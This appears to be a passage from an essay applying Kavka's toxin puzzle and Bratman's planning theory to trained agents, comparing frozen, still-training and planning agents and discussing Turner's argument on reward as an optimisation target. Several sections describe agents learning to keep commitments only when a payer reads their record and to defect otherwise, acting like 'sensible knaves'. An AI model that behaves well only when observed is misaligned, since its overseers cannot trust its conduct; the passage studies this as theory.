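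Bratman's *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises cases in which people stick to an intention without deliberating, because they have habits that govern when they reconsider. He evaluates those habits partly by their consequences, and the toxin process illustrates how this might work. Suppose an agent drinks unless it reconsiders, in which case it always refuses. If it reconsiders on one paid afternoon in five, the payer reads a 0.8 probability that it will drink, and the agent earns 7.36 a day, 1.64 less than an agent that never reconsiders.

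### Frozen, still learning, or planning afresh

How long a disposition to drink lasts depends on what happens to the agent after training. Suppose three agents initially drink 99 per cent of the time. An engineer freezes the first, keeps training the second by an ordinary method, and gives the third a planner that compares the action values again each afternoon.

| What the engineer does | What happens to the disposition | Earnings |
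|---|---|---|
| Freezes the policy | It stays at 99 per cent | About 8.92 a day indefinitely |
| Continues policy-gradient training | It falls to one half in about 1,150 days, at a step size of 0.1 | 4.75 a day by then, and still falling |
| Continues Q-learning with exploration | It lasts until the estimate for refusing rises above the one for drinking | About 0.1 a day afterwards |
| Adds a planner | It disappears at once | 0 |

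The planner only has to compare −1 for drinking with 0 for refusing. If the payer reads the whole agent, including the planner, it sees that the agent will refuse, so it never pays. The agent would profit only if the payer read the underlying policy but overlooked the planner, and so misread the agent's disposition. An engineer could instead restrict the planner to acts that fit the commitment, as Gauthier recommends, and the agent would keep drinking.

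If the estimate included the payer's response, continued training would instead raise the probability of drinking. Of the agents in the table, only the frozen one is safe from drifting towards refusal.

Freezing an agent makes it keep its commitment reliably, but only because the agent can no longer adjust when the commitment stops being worthwhile. If the billionaire began to pay everybody regardless of their disposition, the frozen agent would keep drinking and lose 1 a day for nothing. The planner and the agents still in training would adjust, although the policy-gradient agent would do so slowly. This is a simple form of Bratman's worry about policy worship.

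Frozen parameters don't guarantee fixed behaviour in a language model, either. The model can reason before each choice, and its answer depends on its prompt, so it could reach a different conclusion about the toxin on Tuesday than on Monday with the same weights. In this respect it is partly a planner, and a good argument for refusing could lead it to refuse, much as the planner in the table does.

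### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward reinforces whatever processes in the agent led to it, and that the agent need not come to care about reward itself. In his example, a person trains an agent by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens the agent's tendency to recognise rubbish and pick it up. Even if the agent later learns what the button does, it may have no interest in pressing it. If he is right, a capable agent will not necessarily end up refusing just because refusing brings more reward in the afternoon.

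Turner acknowledges that some theorems guarantee convergence to the policy with the most reward, but he doubts that they apply to realistic agents, because they require the agent to explore very widely. A person might avoid a drug because they know it would be so rewarding that it would change what they want. Similarly, an agent that has learned to value keeping its word might avoid experimenting with breaking it.

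This supports the idea that a frozen policy could go on drinking even if the agent understood that refusing would bring more reward. The disposition is much less protected while training continues. Under the simplest policy-gradient update, each drink would slightly weaken the disposition, even in an agent that had resolved never to refuse, unless its probability of drinking were exactly 1. On Turner's own account of reward, the penalty for drinking weakens the processes that led the agent to drink, whatever the agent values.

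Turner considers a related objection, that an agent might press the reward button by accident early in training and so learn to press it again. He proposes keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. The same solution would not work for refusal in Kavka's puzzle, because the agent must be free to refuse.

One critic replied to Turner that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything, but doubted the particular departures from reward-seeking that he described. The critic pointed out that deep reinforcement learning typically uses gradient descent to find policies that get a lot of reward. Turner's essay also deals mainly with model-free policy-gradient methods, and he had not yet analysed what happens when training starts from a language model. He allowed that an agent trained on many different tasks might come to think about reward, because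 all the tasks have reward in common. Such an agent would have the knowledge and the motive to refuse the toxin.

### From promises that pay to promises that don't

An agent would probably learn to keep commitments when doing so benefits it, for example with partners who remember. Whether it would also keep them when doing so doesn't benefit it depends on what exactly it has learned. Turner illustrates the difficulty with an agent that is rewarded only for reaching a goal, where the goal is also the only red object around. Training then favours reaching red objects just as strongly as reaching the goal.

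Something similar happens when the payer reads the agent's record. Training reinforces drinking, but the agent could learn either "drink whenever you have been paid" or "drink whenever refusing would cost you later payments". These rules lead to different acts only when no later payments are at stake, so training without such cases rewards both equally. Parfit mentions an earlier example of an agent that follows the second kind of rule, David Hume's "sensible knave", who observes the general rule and takes advantage of all the exceptions.

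A tabular Q-learner can't apply what it learns about one payer to another if the two appear as different states. A neural network usually treats similar states similarly, so its disposition could carry over from one payer to another, at least at first.

Suppose an agent's payer reads its record on some paid afternoons and is Kavka's billionaire on the rest. If the agent cannot tell which payer it faces, it has to treat both cases alike. With a daily discount factor of 0.9, drinking is worth 80 more than refusing when the payer reads the record, and 1 less when the payer is the billionaire. Drinking is therefore better on average if the payer reads the record on more than one paid afternoon in 81. So a few payers that read the record could sustain a habit of keeping commitments that also covers many cases where keeping them is locally irrational.

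The habit is fragile, however, because the agent gains by learning to tell the cases apart. Once it can recognise the billionaire from its observations, and training includes enough afternoons with him, ordinary methods will favour drinking with the partners who remember and refusing with him. A natural conjecture is that more capable agents will notice such differences sooner and so become knaves more easily. They might also understand that others are reading their policy, which would give them a reason to want a broader disposition to keep commitments, but ordinary training would not reward them for acting on that reason.

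There is little direct evidence either way. Training Kimi K2.6 on a single game shifted its answers about decision theory on many kinds of problem, so the effects of training can spread. But that training taught the model to defect, and the evidence consists of its stated opinions, not commitments it kept or broke. It remains a conjecture that training a model on promises it benefits from keeping would spread a tendency to keep commitments as widely, or that this tendency would survive further training on cases where the model benefits from breaking a promise.
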